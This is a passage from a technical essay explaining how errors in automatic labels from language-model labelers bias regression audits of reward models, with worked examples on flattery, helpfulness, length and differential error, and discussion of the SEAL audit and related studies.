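In the bottom row, almost 95% of the labels are correct, but the estimate is only about a seventh of the true value. Among 10,000 responses, the labeler marks 575 as flattering, and only 80 of those are. Accuracy rises down the table because the labeler is better at recognizing unflattering responses, which make up a larger share of each lower row. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), which is mainly about regressions with a predicted *outcome*, also warns that high predictive accuracy does not guarantee valid inference.

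When a feature is rare, false positives shrink the coefficient much more than missed cases do. With 10% flattery, a labeler that found every flattering response but kept its 45 false positives would multiply the coefficient by 0.690. One that still missed 20 flattering responses but had no false positives would multiply it by 0.978. An auditor may therefore get a better estimate from a labeler that marks only the clearest cases. A labeler with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.995 misses half of the flattery, but its factor is 0.864 and the naive estimate is 1.73.

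The coefficient shrinks partly because a yes-or-no label overstates what the labeler knows. In the 10% example, a marked response has a 64% chance of being flattering and an unmarked one a 2.3% chance. If the auditor entered 0.64 and 0.023 into the regression instead of 1 and 0, the error would be of the Berkson kind. The gap in reward would still be 1.23 points, but the gap in the regressor would be 0.617 instead of 1, so the estimated coefficient would be 1.23 / 0.617 = 2. Regression calibration, one of the standard corrections, builds on this substitution.

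### How far the rule holds

If PPV and NPV add up to more than 1, the attenuation factor for a yes-or-no feature is positive, so the naive estimate has the right sign on average. A feature with no effect gets an estimate of about zero. Random error in a single feature can therefore hide a preference for flattery, but it won't systematically produce a false one. This no longer holds when the regression includes several features, because error in one label can change the coefficient on another.

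The rule also has exceptions when only one feature is mislabeled. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists several for epidemiologists. One is that when a feature has more than two categories, nondifferential error can push some of its coefficients away from zero. Suppose a labeler sorts responses into no flattery, mild flattery and strong flattery, and the reward model rewards only strong flattery. If the labeler puts some strong cases in the mild category, mild flattery will appear to earn points that it doesn't earn. SEAL's sentiment label, which can be negative, neutral or positive, could be distorted in the same way.

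The shrinkage also holds only on average. In a small dataset, chance can push an estimate above the true value even though label error pulls it down, and van Smeden and colleagues warn that estimates that pass a significance test in noisy data are likely to be the ones chance pushed up. An auditor who finds a statistically significant coefficient on flattery in 200 responses therefore can't assume that the true effect is larger.

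Some audits predict which of two responses wins rather than a score, usually with logistic regression. For these audits, the attenuation factor is only an approximation. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation works when the feature's effect is small to moderate or the measurement error is small.

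### Two responses to one prompt

Comparing responses to the same prompt, as Bradley–Terry scores require, makes random label error shrink the coefficient more. Two responses to one prompt tend to be alike, so subtracting one label from the other removes much of the true variation in the feature but doesn't cancel independent label errors.

Return to numerical scores with classical error, and let ρ be the correlation between the true scores of the two responses in a pair. Then

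var(X₁ − X₂) = 2 · var(X) · (1 − ρ)

var(U₁ − U₂) = 2 · var(U)

reliability of the difference = var(X)(1 − ρ) / (var(X)(1 − ρ) + var(U))

If a label has a reliability of 0.8 and its variance is scaled to 1, then var(X) = 0.8 and var(U) = 0.2. With ρ = 0.7, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.545. A true coefficient of 2 would then appear as 1.60 when comparing unrelated responses and as 1.09 when comparing responses within pairs.

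SEAL's prompt fixed effects cause the same loss of reliability, because they also work by subtraction, comparing each response with the average for its prompt. Sampling ten responses per prompt instead of two doesn't restore it if the ten are as similar to each other as the two were. The ratio of true variation to noise stays the same, so the estimate becomes more precise but remains too small.

For yes-or-no labels the loss can be larger. Take 1,000 pairs in which 10% of responses flatter, the true labels within a pair have a correlation of 0.7, and the labeler again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, with independent errors:

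| True state of the pair | Pairs | Pairs whose two labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one response flatters | 54 | 42 |
| Both flatter | 73 | 23 |
| Neither flatters | 873 | 83 |
| Total | 1,000 | 148 |

Only the 148 pairs in the last column contribute to the estimate. In 106 of them, the two responses don't differ in flattery, so flattery's expected contribution to the reward gap is zero. The attenuation factor is 0.27, so the true effect of 2 points appears as 0.55. When the auditor used the same labeler but compared responses without pairing them, the estimate was 1.23.

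SEAL's data have features that make this loss likely. The labeler marked 73% of pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Revel and colleagues also report that the two rewards in a pair are remarkably similar, and that they often couldn't tell the two versions apart when they read entries themselves. If true differences are that rare, even a low error rate could account for a large share of the pairs whose labels differ. Nobody has measured that share, because the audit had no human-coded pairs.

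The calculation assumed independent errors, but a labeler may well make the same mistake on both responses, such as labeling anything written about a user's own poem as flattery. A mistake that raises both labels equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors within a pair have a correlation of c, the error variance of the difference falls to 2 · var(U) · (1 − c). In the numerical example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.545 to 0.706. A correlation of 0.7 raises it to 0.8, the reliability of a single label, and a higher correlation makes the difference more reliable than a single label.

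Revel and colleagues sent the labeler the whole conversation with each response, so the shared text could have pushed both labels in a pair in the same direction. The odd coefficient on the human's vocabulary suggests that this didn't always happen, because that coefficient depends on pairs whose two labels differ. An auditor can estimate the correlation between the errors in a pair's two labels by having people code both responses in each pair, instead of one response from each of many prompts.

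It makes more sense to keep the fixed effects and estimate the extra attenuation that comes with them than to drop them. Without them, the regression would compare scores across prompts instead of within pairs, so anything about a prompt that affects both flattery and reward would bias the coefficient.

### Why more automatic labels don't help

Labeling more responses reduces random variation in the estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias from random labeling errors, because the attenuation factor does not depend on sample size. With 10% flattery and the labeler above, the estimate settles near 1.23 whether the auditor labels ten thousand responses or ten million.

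Battaglia and colleagues work out what this does to confidence intervals. An analysis with a fixed error rate and an ever-larger sample would be uninformative, because sampling noise would vanish and only the bias would remain. They instead let the labeler improve as the dataset grows, so that both stay relevant. Let F be the share of *all* responses that are false positives (4.5% in the flattery example). They assume that √n · F approaches a constant, κ, as the number of responses n increases. In the simplest case, with one yes-or-no feature and as many false positives as missed cases, their theorem gives

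√n · (naive estimate − β) → Normal(mean −κβ / var(X), variance as with correct labels)

The variance is the same as if the auditor had used the true labels, and the usual standard errors estimate it correctly, so the interval has about the right width. But the mean isn't zero unless κ is, so the interval has the wrong center. Dividing by √n to return to reward points gives a shift of F · β / var(X), which doesn't depend on n, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the labeler doesn't improve as the dataset grows, the interval narrows around the wrong value, and the chance that it contains the truth falls toward zero.

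Their simulation shows that even a small amount of label error can shrink a coefficient enough to matter. It has 25,000 observations, a true coefficient of 2, and a feature that is present in 54% of cases and mislabeled in 1.2%. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the attenuation factor is about 0.976, so the naive estimate centers on 1.95. Many auditors would accept an error of 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.03 to either side, and in the simulation such intervals contained the true value around 5% of the time. A regression on 1,000 human-labeled observations alone gave much wider intervals, which contained the true value about as often as they should.

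By the same arithmetic, 1,000 observations with *automatic* labels would have given an interval that contained the truth about 89% of the time. The labels would have been no better, but the interval would have been wide enough to cover most of the bias. κ is only about 0.9 in the simulation, but it would be about 7 in the flattery example with 25,000 responses. The theorem is an approximation for small error rates, so its claim about width is less exact for the flattery example.

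The problem also appears outside simulations. Battaglia and colleagues reanalyzed wages in online job postings, where a language model trained on thousands of human labels had marked which jobs allowed remote work. The labels were highly accurate, but when the researchers estimated the link between remote work and wages separately for each occupation, most of their uncorrected estimates fell outside the confidence intervals they got after correcting for false positives.

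Standard checks on precision won't reveal the bias. An auditor might bootstrap, which means redrawing the dataset many times at random and rerunning the regression to see how much the coefficient varies. Christensen and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap treats the automatic labels as the truth when it generates the new datasets, then uses the same labels in the regression. The simulated regressions therefore contain no labeling error, and their estimates vary by the right amount but are centered on the biased coefficient.

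Extra data can restore some of the statistical power lost to noisy labels, though van Smeden and colleagues note that this may take 50 times as many observations or more when reliability is low. SEAL needs little extra power, since its standard error for harmlessness is only 0.014. If random label error had shrunk the harmlessness coefficient by just 5%, the true value would be 2.20 instead of 2.09, a gap of about eight standard errors. Labeling twice as many pairs with the same model would leave the gap at 0.11 points but shrink the standard error, making the gap eleven standard errors.

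## Can error in one feature change another feature's coefficient?

Random error in a label shrinks that label's own coefficient. If the regression also includes features correlated with the mislabeled one, their coefficients pick up part of its effect. An audit can therefore report a preference for long responses in a reward model whose scores don't depend on length, even if a script measured length perfectly.

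### A false preference for length

Suppose a reward model rewards only helpfulness. With each true feature scaled to have a variance of 1, helpfulness has an effect of 1 and length has an effect of 0. Helpful responses tend to be longer, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. The word counts are exact, but the helpfulness labels contain classical error and have a reliability of 0.6. The audit regression then gives coefficients of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.24 for length.

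Length gets a nonzero coefficient because it carries information about helpfulness that the noisy label misses. If a long and a short response have the same helpfulness label, the long one is probably more helpful, since long responses usually are, so it probably has the higher reward. Because the labels are the same, the regression can only attribute the difference in reward to length.

Removing the part of helpfulness that length predicts reduces the true variance to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 but leaves the error variance at 0.667, because the errors are unrelated to length. The attenuation factor is therefore 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.667) = 0.53, lower than the 0.60 that the label would have on its own. A regression on length alone would give a slope of 0.50, because one more unit of length comes with half a unit of helpfulness on average. The helpfulness label accounts for 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.26 of that slope,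 and the remaining 0.24 is the coefficient on length.

Let λ be the reliability of the helpfulness label, ρ the correlation between the true features, β₁ and β₂ the true effects of helpfulness and length, and b₁ and b₂ the naive estimates. Then

b₁ = β₁ · λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

b₂ = β₂ + ρ · (β₁ − b₁)

In the second line, the naive length coefficient equals the true one plus ρ times the amount lost from the helpfulness coefficient. Zhu, Burgess and Grant (2022), in *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures*, derive an equivalent formula for genetic studies of disease. They warn that researchers could mistake a precisely measured trait with no effect for a cause, and dismiss the real cause because they measured it badly.

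| Correlation | Reliability of helpfulness label | Helpfulness (truth: 1) | Length (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | −0.24 |

In the third row, the audit would rank length above helpfulness. In the last row, where helpful responses tend to be short, the audit would report a penalty on length. *Random measurement error*, using examples from heart disease, also finds that the bias changes direction when the correlation changes sign. Both cases could occur in real audits, since *The Granularity Gap* found both positive and negative correlations between length and sycophancy.

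Comparing responses within pairs makes the problem worse because it lowers label reliability, which fell from 0.8 to 0.545 in the earlier paired example. If helpfulness and length are equally similar within pairs and their differences still have a correlation of 0.5, the false length coefficient doubles from 0.13 to 0.26.

Psychologists have the same problem when they control for something they measured badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates 120 summer days on which heat raises both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. With recorded temperature in the regression, the partial correlation between sales and deaths is −0.02. With people's ratings of how hot it felt instead, which have a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.33 and highly significant. A false effect of this kind appears in 92%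 of 10,000 repetitions.

Larger samples make false findings more likely, since they make any nonzero coefficient easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 30,000 observations and modest correlations of 0.2, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 25% of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at 0.4. They also find that the risk falls again when reliability is very low, because measures that noisy can't be used to detect an effect. The risk doesn't fall in an audit with exact word counts, because the false length coefficient in the example keeps rising toward 0.50 as the helpfulness labels approach pure noise.

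### All the features at once

With many features, we can put the true coefficients in a vector β and the naive ones in a vector b. For classical error,

b = (Σ_X + Σ_U)⁻¹ Σ_X β

where Σ_X is a table of the variances and covariances of the true features, and Σ_U is the same table for the errors. This is the one-feature factor, var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)), with matrices in place of numbers. A more general version also covers yes-or-no labels, provided the error is nondifferential:

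b = Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_WX β

Here Σ_W holds the variances and covariances of the labels, and Σ_WX the covariances between labels and true features. Each column of the matrix Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_WX contains the coefficients from regressing one true feature on all the labels together. An auditor with reference labels can run those regressions. For helpfulness and length, the matrix gives

naive helpfulness = 0.53 · β₁ + 0 · β₂

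naive length = 0.24 · β₁ + 1 · β₂

The exactly measured feature's coefficient includes all of its own effect and some of the other feature's. Signs can change because each naive coefficient is a weighted sum of several true ones. If the reward model in the example penalized length slightly, with a true coefficient of −0.10, the audit's estimate would be +0.14. If both features had noisy labels with a reliability of 0.6 and independent errors, each coefficient would include 0.56 of its own feature's effect and 0.13 of the other's.

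With more features, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. *Multivariate Aspects of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (2024), which covers comparisons between species, quotes an earlier result that the bias can be "of arbitrary sign and magnitude". *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) gives the same warning about variables predicted by a machine-learning model, and extends it to statistical significance.

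The matrix depends on the responses and their labels but not on the reward model. Revel and colleagues used one set of labels to audit their reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf, so the same matrix distorts both columns of their results. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't remove the distortion, because the change in the naive coefficients is the matrix times the change in the true ones. The naive coefficient for harmlessness rose by 2.94. Even if training had changed only the reward for harmlessness, the other naive coefficients could still have changed.

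Refusal, which rose by 0.73, may be an example. A prompt that draws a refusal in one response may well draw a harmful answer in the other, so refusal and harmlessness probably vary together within pairs, and refusals are easy to label. In a separate regression, on a measure of how training shifted the rewards, Revel and colleagues again found large effects for both features: 10.9 for refusal and 8.2 for harmlessness in the chosen response, and −7.9 and −9.2 in the rejected one. Both effects could be real, or only one could be, with part of it showing up in the other feature's coefficient. We would need reference labels for both features to tell which.

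### Errors that labels share

The calculations so far assumed that errors in different labels are independent. A language model that scores several attributes in one reply may break this assumption, because the earlier scores are part of its input when it writes each later one. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for a similar tendency in people to let a general impression influence their ratings of separate attributes.

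Suppose the second feature is honesty instead of length, and the same model labels both. Honesty has no effect on the reward, the true features again have a correlation of 0.5, and both labels have a reliability of 0.6. The result depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the errors | Helpfulness (truth: 1) | Honesty (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
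| 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.17 |

In the middle row, the errors are correlated exactly as much as the true features are, and the transfer disappears. In the last row, the reward model appears to penalize honesty. When two responses have the same helpfulness label, a higher honesty label here mostly means that the labeler rated that response too generously. Its helpfulness label is probably inflated too, so its reward is lower than that label would suggest.

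This could explain SEAL's odd penalties on coherence and honesty, which the labeler scored in the same reply as helpfulness. But the real regression had 15 features and mostly yes-or-no labels, and nobody has measured how the errors in those labels are correlated.

The best-known evidence of shared error comes from GPT-4, an older model. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had it score summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article) had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores.

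Some of that gap may not be halo. Stureborg and colleagues accept that part of the association is valid, since a good summary often does well on both. Noise also lowers the correlation between the human scores, which is 0.315. If those scores had a reliability of 0.66, about the agreement the study reports between annotators, removing the noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.48. In a second test, GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less well with experts' scores when the model gave them after other scores. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence was scored first and 0.368 when it was scored fourth.

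The closest follow-up with recent models, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on student essays. It measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that remains after a statistical model has accounted for the essay's quality and the rater's severity. This is closer to what an auditor needs than a raw correlation, which mixes shared error with true association. On Portuguese essays, halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

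Trained human raters had halo as well. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same two sets of English essays, the median model scored 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison across different essays had suggested that models have more halo than people, and he treats the question of which has more as unresolved. The human scores matter for audits because reference labels can have a halo too. If one coder labels every feature of a response, the errors that coder makes across features go into the standard used to correct the labeler.

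Asking about each attribute separately seems to reduce halo effects. In Sunkavalli's exploratory test on six cheaper models, separate calls cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time in its main runs, following earlier advice on avoiding halo effects. But separate calls cost more. SEAL would have needed 6.1 million requests instead of 321,600 if it had used one call for each feature.

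Putting the questions in one prompt also changes the answers in ways that may be unrelated to halo. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on criteria judged one at a time with its verdicts on the same criteria judged in a list. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so the differences weren't random.

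If the verdicts on each list of ten had changed independently, about 30% of lists would have matched (0.887^10), so the changes look fairly scattered. The paper doesn't measure whether errors on different criteria are correlated. Even scattered errors would attenuate coefficients and shift effects from one to another.

Scoring each feature in a separate call can't remove errors that have a common cause in the text. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and style among the causes of errors that different language models share. If long responses look better to a labeler, they may get inflated scores for helpfulness in one call and for coherence in the next.

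When length is in the regression, this kind of bias can lower the length coefficient. Suppose the helpfulness labels in the first example also rise by 0.3 for each unit of length, regardless of true helpfulness. The helpfulness coefficient stays at 0.53, but the length coefficient falls from 0.24 to 0.08 because it has to offset the part of the labels that comes from length. If the labels rise by 0.5 per unit instead, the length coefficient falls to −0.03. A near-zero length coefficient can therefore come from two errors that happen to cancel.

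### What dropping collinear features solves

Auditors often remove features that the others predict too well, as Revel and colleagues did with their 80% limit. Collinearity is usually measured with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. Collinearity multiplies the variance of the feature's coefficient by this factor. For two labels with a correlation of 0.979, R² is 0.958 and the factor is 24, so the standard error is about five times as large as for uncorrelated labels. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) points out that collinearity can make coefficients unstable even in a large dataset.

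Dropping one of the two labels removes this instability, but the remaining coefficient can still pick up the dropped feature's effect. If the auditor in the first example dropped the helpfulness label, the length coefficient would rise from 0.24 to 0.50. Dropping length instead would give a helpfulness coefficient of 0.60 and no false effect, but only because length has no true effect in that example. If length had a true effect of 0.30, the helpfulness coefficient would be 0.69, a mixture of the two features' effects.

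Label noise also makes the test miss collinearity. Suppose helpfulness and length have a true correlation of 0.9, so each predicts 81% of the other's variance, which exceeds the 80% limit. If the helpfulness label has a reliability of 0.6, it shares only 49% of its variance with length, and both features stay in the regression. The naive estimates are then 0.22 for helpfulness and 0.70 for length. Passing the test shows that the *labels* are distinct enough for the regression to give precise estimates, but in this case those estimates are wrong.

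### Could label noise make metadata look important?

Many studies of reward models mix exact records with automatic labels, the combination that produces false effects. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) ask which features of a preference pair explain whether a reward model has memorized it. They use two public datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 chatbots, and Community Alignment (COMMUNITY in the paper) has 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one model.

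The researchers trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from five. They recorded the average probability that the models gave to the human's choice in each case. The difference between the two averages is the memorization score. A small neural network then predicted each of these three quantities from the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses, plus information about the user and the conversation. Its R² is the share of variance it explained in pairs set aside for testing:

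| Quantity predicted | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the pair was in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability when the pair was held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Difference (memorization) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A neural network has no coefficients to read off, so Verhoeven and colleagues used Shapley values. These divide each prediction among the features, by averaging how much a feature changes the prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features. For memorization, the average size of each group's contribution was:

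| Feature group | Source | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the response | Recorded | 0.45 | Does not vary |
| How strongly users preferred the choice | Users' scores in PRISM, estimated in Community Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| User's background | Self-reported | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | Computed | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Emotions | Classifier | 0.09 | 0.12 |
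| Behaviors such as refusal | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which chatbot wrote a response, and that sycophancy contributes little. They are "reasonably confident" in the automatic labels because earlier work had validated the tools and prompts, but they don't report comparing the labels with human labels on these two datasets.

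Label noise could partly explain why chatbot identity ranks first in PRISM, though the paper does not test this hypothesis. Chatbots differ in how often they flatter, refuse or hedge, so a chatbot's name helps predict the true value of every feature that GPT-4.1-nano might mislabel. A network trained to predict well would use the name as a proxy for those values, just as the regression used length as a proxy for helpfulness.

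Labeling error can make chatbot identity rank first among the features even when it has no effect of its own. Suppose, in a linear model, that the outcome depends equally on four features and not at all on chatbot identity. A quarter of each feature's variance lies between chatbots, the chatbots that score high on one feature score high on all four, and each label has a reliability of 0.6. Chatbot identity then contributes a standard deviation of 0.94 to the predictions, compared with 0.68 for each label. If the chatbots' averages on the four features were unrelated, identity would contribute only 0.47 and would no longer rank first.

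The ranking gives the hypothesis mixed support. The sycophancy labels come from a small model judging a difficult feature, and they rank near the bottom in both datasets, as the hypothesis predicts. But the sycophancy group has only three features, compared with 28 for emotions, and that alone may explain its low total. In Community Alignment, the top-ranked feature is an estimate of how strongly users preferred a response, based on the choices of other users who saw the same prompt. If noise alone determined the ranking, this feature should have ranked lower.

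Chatbot identity could also rank high for reasons unrelated to label noise. It is a proxy for every stylistic habit missing from the feature list, and a reward model may respond to those habits. The paper also describes its Shapley values as conditional, which means a feature can receive a high value merely because it is correlated with one that matters, even when every label is correct. Relabeling the PRISM responses with a more accurate labeler and refitting the network would test whether label noise contributes to chatbot identity's high rank. If it does, chatbot identity's contribution should fall as the labels improve.

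## What if the labeler's errors follow the reward?

The formulas so far assumed nondifferential error, meaning that once we know a response's true features, its label gives no further information about the reward. That assumption fails if the labeler and the reward model both respond to some other quality of the text, such as polish. Suppose the labeler calls some polished but useless answers helpful, and the reward model scores the same answers highly because they are polished. Responses labeled helpful will then have higher rewards on average, even if helpfulness has no effect on the score. Statisticians call this *differential* error. Unlike random error in a single label, which can only hide a preference, it can make an audit find a preference that the reward model doesn't have.

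### The bias it adds

Let the reward be r = α + βX + e, where e is the part of the reward that the true feature does not explain, and let the label be W = X + U. By construction, e is uncorrelated with X, but it may now be correlated with the label error U. Then

cov(r, W) = β · cov(X, W) + cov(U, e)

naive slope = β · cov(X, W) / var(W) + cov(U, e) / var(W)

The first term is the true coefficient times the attenuation factor. The added term doesn't contain β, so it remains even when the feature has no effect. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) gives the same formula for text labeled by language models and notes that economists have known such results since 1994.

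Suppose the reward model ignores a feature, so β = 0. If var(X) = 1 and var(U) = 0.667, the reliability is 0.6. If e has a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.3 with U, the covariance of e and U is 0.3 × 0.817 × 2 = 0.49, and the audit's estimated coefficient is 0.49 / 1.667 = 0.29. With only 1,000 responses, this false estimate would be about six standard errors from zero.

More accurate labels reduce this bias slowly. Attenuation depends on the variance of the errors, but cov(U, e) depends on their standard deviation, which falls more slowly. The table keeps the correlation at 0.3:

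| Reliability of label | Estimate if true effect is 0 | If it is 1 | If it is −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.08 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.05 | −0.24 |

Raising reliability from 0.60 to 0.90 removes five-sixths of the error variance but only slightly more than a third of the false effect. In the last column, the least reliable labeler makes a real penalty look like a premium. An estimate can also be nearly right by chance, as in the 0.80 row, where attenuation and the added bias almost cancel for a true effect of 1.

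The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example with 10% flattery, the labeler correctly marked 80 of 1,000 responses as flattering and wrongly marked 45. Suppose flattery has no effect on the reward, but those 45 responses are unusually polished and score one point more than the unflattering responses that the labeler left unmarked. If the other errors are random, the audit will overestimate the effect of flattery as 0.39 points.

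An auditor can remove the bias by measuring its cause and including that measure in the regression. Suppose polish is unrelated to helpfulness, and one standard deviation of polish adds 1 point to the reward and 0.49 to the helpfulness label. This alone would produce the covariance of 0.49. Including an exact measure of polish would eliminate the false helpfulness coefficient, but a polish label with reliability 0.5 and independent errors would reduce it only from 0.29 to 0.16. SEAL's regression includes such a control, an eloquence label, but eloquence was among the features that labelers in its stability check disagreed on most.

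Differential error also weakens SEAL's comparison of the reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf. With nondifferential error, the coefficients change only when the true effect of some listed feature changes. Differential error adds a bias that depends on e, which differs between the two reward models. Training that changed only how strongly the model rewards polish could therefore change the coefficient on a helpfulness label.

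### Do labelers and reward models make the same mistakes?

Reward models and language-model evaluators share some biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) generated pairs of responses that differed in a single quality, such as length or vagueness, and compared both kinds of model's choices with people's. Both chose the longer, vaguer or more sycophantic response more often than people did. Vagueness was among the qualities where both differed most from people.

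Differential error also requires the two models to go wrong on the same responses. The closest recent evidence compares labelers with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models choose the better of two responses and checked their choices against trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors on multiple-choice questions.

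The correlation was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones. This is somewhat reassuring for audits, because many open reward models are built on small models, while auditors tend to use a leading model as the labeler. In the example, lowering the correlation between U and e from 0.3 to 0.07 would lower the false coefficient from 0.29 to 0.07. But Hossain and colleagues didn't test any reward models, and errors in choosing the better response are not the same as errors in labeling one feature.

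### SEAL's agreement rates

SEAL has evidence on a labeler and a reward model together. Revel and colleagues worked out which response in each pair gpt-4-turbo would prefer from its own labels. A response labeled helpful beat one labeled unhelpful, and harmlessness broke ties. They then compared this preference with the human annotator's choice, after sorting the pairs by whether each reward model gave the human's choice the higher score:

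| Reward model agreed with the human | Share of all pairs | Labeler agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither time | 18% | 34% |

The agreement rates cover only about 27% of the pairs, because the labels gave no preference when both responses had the same two labels. Within that 27%, the labeler and the reward model tended to disagree with the human choice on the same pairs. Among the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times, the labeler disagreed with the human choice on 66%.

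Perhaps the humans were right and the two models share an error. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models, although developers trained them independently, interpret helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, which sometimes differs from the annotators' interpretation. If the models' interpretation is mistaken, the labels contain differential error, and the coefficients on helpfulness and harmlessness partly measure the mistake.

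The other reading is that the annotators sometimes chose the worse response, and both models correctly preferred the better one. This could account for the whole pattern even if the two models' errors were independent. Suppose the annotators chose the worse response in 20% of pairs, the trained reward model in 10% and the labeler in 16%, all independently. The labeler would then agree with the annotators on 82% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as they did, and on 37% of the rest. Combining the rows of the table gives 82% and 38%, assuming the labeler had a preference equally often in each row. This match doesn't prove that the errors were independent, because we chose three error rates to fit three observed numbers.

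Other audits of hh-rlhf make annotator mistakes plausible. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) used exploratory analysis and human evaluation, and found quality problems and a poorly defined concept of harmlessness. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) removed 1,023 of 2,307 pairs from one harmlessness subset as empty, repetitive, toxic or vague, compared with 96 of 2,341 from a helpfulness subset. In one removed pair, the *chosen* response told the user "I think you need to get a new mom." A toxic chosen response doesn't prove that the annotator chose wrongly, though, because the other response may have been worse.

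Even a correct human preference can't replace a reference label for helpfulness. An annotator may prefer the less helpful response because it is safer or more honest. The labeler can then disagree with the annotator's choice and still be right about helpfulness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is similarly ambiguous, because it found correlated errors across two kinds of automatic judge but could not determine how much of the correlation came from shared training and how much from disagreement among the human raters. To decide between the readings of SEAL, someone would have to label the helpfulness and harmlessness of individual responses without seeing the annotators' choices or the rewards.

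### Accurate labels can still change the conclusion

The best-documented example of differential error comes from communication research. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) examines Perspective, a toxicity classifier from an Alphabet subsidiary, using 448,000 comments from news sites. The comments had human labels for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective matched the human toxicity labels 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer disclosed such an identity. The correlation between error and disclosure was only 0.12.

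They then predicted identity disclosure from a comment's toxicity, its number of likes and the interaction of the two. This regression has the same structure as an audit with differential error, since toxicity is a mislabeled feature whose errors follow the outcome. With Perspective's labels, the regression did not show a direct relationship between likes and disclosure that appeared with human labels. Likes are an exact count, so errors in the toxicity labels had changed the coefficient on a feature measured without error.

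In another regression, with toxicity as the outcome, Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes, while the human labels showed no detectable effect. This false finding shows that automatic labels can mislead, but it doesn't apply directly to reward-model audits, where the outcome is the reward, which is measured without error.

In a simulation in the same paper, labeling errors reversed the sign of a coefficient. The classifier was right 74% of the time, and its labels had a correlation of −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the true features left unexplained. This correlation was enough to reverse the sign because the true features explained only 10% of the outcome's variance, so the unexplained part was large compared with the effect under study. The same could happen in an audit if its features explain little of the reward.

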